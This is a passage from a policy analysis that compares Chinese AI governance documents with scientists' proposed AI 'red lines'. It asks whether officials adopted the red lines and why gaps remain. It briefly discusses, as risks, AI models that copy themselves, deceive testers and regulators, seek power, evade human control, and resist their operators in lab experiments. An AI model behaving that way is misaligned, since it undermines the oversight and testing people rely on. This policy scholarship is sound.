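| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Covered only in general terms | Named as a risk | Named as a risk | Covered only in general terms | Covered only in general terms |
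| Carrying out cyberattacks | Covered only in general terms | Named as a risk | Named as a risk (probably) | Covered only in general terms | Covered only in general terms |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | Covered only in general terms | Covered only in general terms | Covered only in general terms (probably) | Covered only in general terms | Covered only in general terms |

The column for Framework 2.0 relies on secondary accounts. SESEC reports that the framework keeps the first edition's structure and adds detail, so its catalogue of risks very likely still includes cyberattacks. Sheehan and Singer don't mention deception when they describe the catastrophic risks it covers.

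None of the red lines is "absent", but this means less than it seems to, because a broad phrase can cover almost anything. Xi said that AI should be a "trusted tool" (可信工具), which excludes a chatbot that invents train times as well as a model that deceives its designers.

The requirement of human control, which the Initiative and Xi's speech share, was the hardest to classify because it only partly overlaps with the Beijing red line on self-copying. The requirement has no exceptions, and a model that secretly copied itself would plainly violate it. But a company that let an AI agent copy itself onto new servers whenever traffic rose, and kept a switch to shut down every copy, could fairly claim to be in control. The Beijing red line would still forbid this, because it requires people to assist with the copying as well as approve it.

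The Initiative comes closer to a prohibition on weapons than its general wording suggests. It says that AI development should comply with applicable international law (遵守适用的国际法), which includes the conventions against biological and chemical weapons. The Beijing red line refers to the same conventions. A government that used AI to develop a nerve agent would therefore be acting against the Initiative, but only because it would be breaking a treaty that already binds most countries. The scientists were also concerned about models that substantially help people design such weapons. The Initiative doesn't mention this and has only a general clause on misuse by terrorists, extremists and criminals.

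Framework 1.0 contains another near-prohibition. TC260 says that AI systems "should not provide services that go beyond the preset scope", and that developers should remove features that people might abuse. A travel-booking assistant that explained how to grow a pathogen would break the scope rule. But the developer or operator sets the scope, so the rule wouldn't stop a company from offering a model meant to explain how to grow pathogens.

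The Frameworks cover only half of the red line on replication. Both mention AI that copies itself, but their passages on uncontrollable AI don't mention a model that improves itself or builds a more capable successor. Framework 2.0 warns of sudden "leaps" in intelligence, but the warning, as China Daily quotes it, doesn't give their cause.

TC260 describes cyberattacks more broadly than the red line does. Its description includes phishing emails and password cracking by people who use AI as a tool, whereas the scientists wanted to forbid AI that carries out seriously damaging attacks by itself.

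Framework 1.0 treats the difficulty of understanding a model as a technical fault, warning of "black-box" algorithms whose results people can't predict or trace. Deception is a different problem, because a deceptive model gives its testers a false picture of what it can do. Deception counts as covered in general terms because better explanations of a model's reasoning would help with both problems. The lack of a specific reference to deception matters because TC260 relies heavily on testing, and test results can't be trusted if a model can fool its testers.

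TC260 has probably addressed this omission since. The American institute MIRI reports that TC260 identified deception as a risk of AI models in September 2026, after all five documents in the table.

### Shared concern or influence?

Scientists and officials can worry about the same dangers because they read the same research. Good evidence that the red lines influenced a state document would therefore be something hard to explain otherwise, such as a distinctive phrase shared with the scientists' statement, a drafter who had signed it or an official who cited it.

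The Initiative's sentence on human control can't have come from the scientists' red lines. The CAC's website carried the Initiative on 18 October 2023, five months before the Beijing statement, according to a footnote in Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*, a study of AI governance at the United Nations. China's ethical norms of 2021 already contained a similar sentence. When Xi used the Initiative's sentence in 2026, he was repeating China's earlier position.

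Framework 1.0 came out six months after the Beijing statement, so the drafters had time to use it. But the framework's wording on weapons and cyberattacks is much closer to that of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order defined the models of most concern partly by three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

The order referred to models that make it easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons. The official English version of Framework 1.0 also refers to non-experts and uses the same four verbs in the same sequence. On cyberattacks, both texts describe the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities against "a wide range of potential targets". The Beijing statement contains neither phrase. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, although TC260 or its translators may have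 found the wording in another text that borrowed it from the order.

The order's remaining danger was a model that evades human control through "deception or obfuscation". TC260's catalogue of risks has no equivalent. If the drafters were working from the American list, they left out the item that corresponds to the scientists' fifth red line. They may have found it too speculative in 2024, but that is a guess, and they did include AI becoming self-aware.

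Of the remedies they propose, the scientists and TC260 agree most closely on registration above a threshold. But TC260 could have taken the idea from elsewhere, since Biden's order also required companies to report on models above a computing threshold, and Chinese regulators were already registering algorithms. The two also had different purposes, as the IDAIS signatories wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", while TC260 wanted registered systems to have adequate protection throughout their life.

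If the red lines influenced Framework 1.0, they most likely did so in its passage on AI becoming uncontrollable, which mentions self-replication and the pursuit of power. Chinese research is another plausible source for that passage. *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) reports that Chinese researchers were already evaluating models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". It counts nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI and identifies 11 key research groups. Self-awareness is in Framework 1.0 but not among the red lines, so at least part of the passage must have come from somewhere else.

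If TC260 took its ideas from those papers, scientists influenced it, but their call for prohibitions did not. A researcher can measure whether a model seeks power without wanting the government to ban power-seeking.

#### Drafters and citations

Sheehan and Singer report that Framework 2.0 acknowledges leading research laboratories and universities among its contributors, but they don't say which ones. A simple check would be to compare the full acknowledgements with the signatures on the Beijing statement. If BAAI or Zeng Yi's institute were listed, people who had endorsed the red lines would have had a direct way to propose them to the drafters.

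According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the 24 experts who signed the Beijing statement included British government officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* records that the red lines were presented in Beijing to senior Chinese officials and to company chiefs such as Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.ai. The scientists thus reached both people who could impose the red lines and people who would have to obey them. But the presentation shows only that the officials knew about the proposal.

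CAICT's 2026 report mentions the scientists' later Shanghai statement, and this is better documented. The mention shows that researchers close to a ministry had read the statement, but not that they accepted it.

#### How much do scholars matter?

When Framework 2.0 came out, Geopolitechs, a blog on Chinese technology policy, wrote that academics and prominent commentators were still debating AI governance intensely, but that the government had become much more cautious and many of these debates seemed to have limited influence on policy.

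This is an observer's impression, and Geopolitechs doesn't trace any particular idea from a scholar to a document, but the content of the Frameworks fits the impression fairly well. Besides the prohibitions themselves, the scientists called for proof of safety and an international audit, and neither demand has an obvious counterpart in the Frameworks.

But research institutes helped to write Framework 2.0, so experts can shape the guidance from inside a drafting group even if officials ignore what academics publish. TC260's recognition of deception as a risk is further evidence against the blog's view, because the scientists had devoted their Shanghai meeting to the subject 14 months earlier, in July 2025. This evidence isn't strong, because by the time TC260 recognized the risk, laboratories had published experiments in which models resisted their operators, and TC260's experts could have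 read those themselves.

### The official response to the Global Call

A single Chinese-language web search found no direct reply to the Global Call for AI Red Lines from the Foreign Ministry, the CAC or China's mission to the United Nations. The search didn't cover the ministry's daily briefings or the CAC's and the mission's own websites, so it may have missed a reply.

Chinese state media did report the appeal. CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) appeared the morning after the launch and noted that ten Nobel laureates had signed. The use of "red lines" in the English headline suggests the term isn't taboo, at least when the audience is foreign.

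Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had a good opportunity to respond to the Global Call on 25 September 2025, when he spoke at a United Nations meeting on AI governance three days after the call was launched in the same city. The official English text of his speech, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), doesn't mention the Global Call or red lines, and doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". Ma set out five principles for AI governance: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action.

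Ma spoke almost entirely about what countries should do with AI and who should have a say in it, whereas the campaign argued for limits on AI. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes one of the campaign's organisers, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, as saying that countries unable to agree on what they want to do with AI must at least agree on what it must never do.

His omission isn't a rejection, because a diplomat at the launch of a UN dialogue that China had supported has little reason to discuss a private campaign. But the appeal had been in the news all week, so he could easily have welcomed it if Beijing had wanted him to.

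### Why the gap exists

#### Development comes first

Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing puts development ahead of risk. They point to the Party's AI+ plan to spread AI through the economy and government, and write that AI could help China with some of its most serious problems, including falling prices and an ageing population.

China's priorities at the United Nations support their view. On 23 September 2025, the day after the Global Call, China launched an initiative for international cooperation on applying AI. In his 2026 speech, Xi put innovation first among his four recommendations and valued the core industries of the "smart economy" at more than a trillion yuan.

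This explanation fits both documents for use at home and proposals to other countries, but it fits some red lines better than others. It helps explain why Beijing hasn't banned AI that builds its own successor, since companies want models to help with research and a ban could cost them a great deal. It explains less well why Beijing hasn't banned models that copy themselves without permission, which would cost companies very little. China also accepts considerable costs to control what chatbots say. If regulators made a Chinese company hold back a profitable model because of a dangerous ability, that would be evidence against the idea that development always comes first.

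#### Keeping something to negotiate with

A government may agree with a rule but delay saying so because it hopes to get something in return. Jeremy Chan of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested something similar about nuclear weapons in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. He and his colleague Rick Waters thought China already shared the American view that humans must control nuclear launches. Chan cited a UN speech in which China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that relevant weapon systems should be under human control at all times. But Chan thought Beijing might be reluctant to make an explicit pledge while it had other unresolved issues with Washington.

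In November 2024 Xi and Biden affirmed the principle together. This is the best evidence for the bargaining explanation, since it shows that the lack of a public commitment doesn't always mean disagreement. But it is a single case, and there is no evidence that China received anything in return.

The explanation doesn't work for the Frameworks, which are mainly for use at home.

Bargaining isn't an entirely convincing explanation abroad either. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji quote Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, who told the Security Council that the United States firmly opposed centralised international control of AI. China could have proposed red lines, almost certain that Washington would refuse, and won some credit without giving anything up. If Washington offered a mutual ban on one of the five behaviours and Beijing declined without asking for anything in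 return, bargaining would be a poor explanation.

#### Distrust of other countries' rules

Chinese officials often openly object to rules that they think would keep China behind. Ma warned against AI becoming "an instrument of hegemony". In its 2025 statement on cybersecurity to the UN's disarmament committee, China called it unacceptable for one country to set rules for others (单方面为他国设定规则不可接受) and asked governments to avoid vague concepts that lack consensus. An official could easily put "red line" in that category. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, described Xi's July 2026 objection to "overstretching" national security as a rebuke to American curbs on sharing technology.

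The scientists' own statement gives such an official reasons for concern. Besides the red lines, it calls for measures to prevent the "proliferation of the most dangerous technologies". Washington could cite that call to defend its limits on chip sales, even though the signatories also wanted broad access to the benefits of AI.

Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, give the most developed version of this argument in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. They criticise proposals to control AI like nuclear technology, and cite Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Beijing red lines, as a leading example of a proponent. They argue that strict controls would confine AI to a small circle, widen the gap between countries and slow innovation.

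Su and Jia also doubt that such controls would work. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they don't always know where it is. With AI, they write, regulators and developers share a "common ignorance" (共同无知), because nobody can predict what the risks will be or where they will appear. They add that the great powers had a clear bottom line (底线) during the nuclear rivalry, but that there is no agreed "risk bottom line" (风险底线) for AI.

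This objection is reasonable against a complete system of control but weaker against a short list of red lines. Governments don't need to foresee every danger to forbid a few they can already describe. The lack of an agreed bottom line is also a reason to negotiate one.

Whether red lines would preserve an American lead depends on their design. Suppose American models can do something dangerous a year before Chinese ones. A ban on every model would hit American companies first and give Chinese companies time to catch up, while a ban that exempted existing models would preserve the American lead. Beijing could ask for the first kind, so distrust alone doesn't explain why it has proposed neither.

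There is less evidence that China is also worried about inspection. The officials' complaints are about unequal rules, not about foreign inspectors examining Chinese models. A government so protective of its secrets probably would not welcome inspectors, but that is an inference. The whole explanation would look much weaker if China invited foreign experts to test its most advanced models or proposed a way to verify a ban.

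#### Letting scientists go first

The remaining possibility is that officials are watching how the red lines fare before committing themselves. The magazine Noema's comparison of the scientists' dialogues with Pugwash supports a weaker version of this idea, but nobody has shown that Chinese officials planned it that way.

TC260's recognition of deception is the best evidence that the scientists' concerns have reached state documents. The scientists called for red lines on deception before the state committee named it, but the committee did not prohibit it.

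State funding is weak evidence of which proposals the government will follow, because the same fund has supported opposing views. Weng, the Party School student who proposed a safety threshold for AI, wrote with support from a major project of the National Social Science Fund on national security law. The fund also supported Su and Jia, who argue against strict controls.

The formal standard for grading AI risks, which TC260 began to organise in September 2025, should be a fair test of whether officials adopt red lines that scientists proposed first. By then, TC260's experts had had a year and a half to consider the scientists' list. If the standard includes a level at which developers must not release a model, the case that officials follow the scientists will look much stronger. If even the highest level requires only more safeguards, officials will appear to have accepted the scientists'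 description of the dangers but rejected their remedy.
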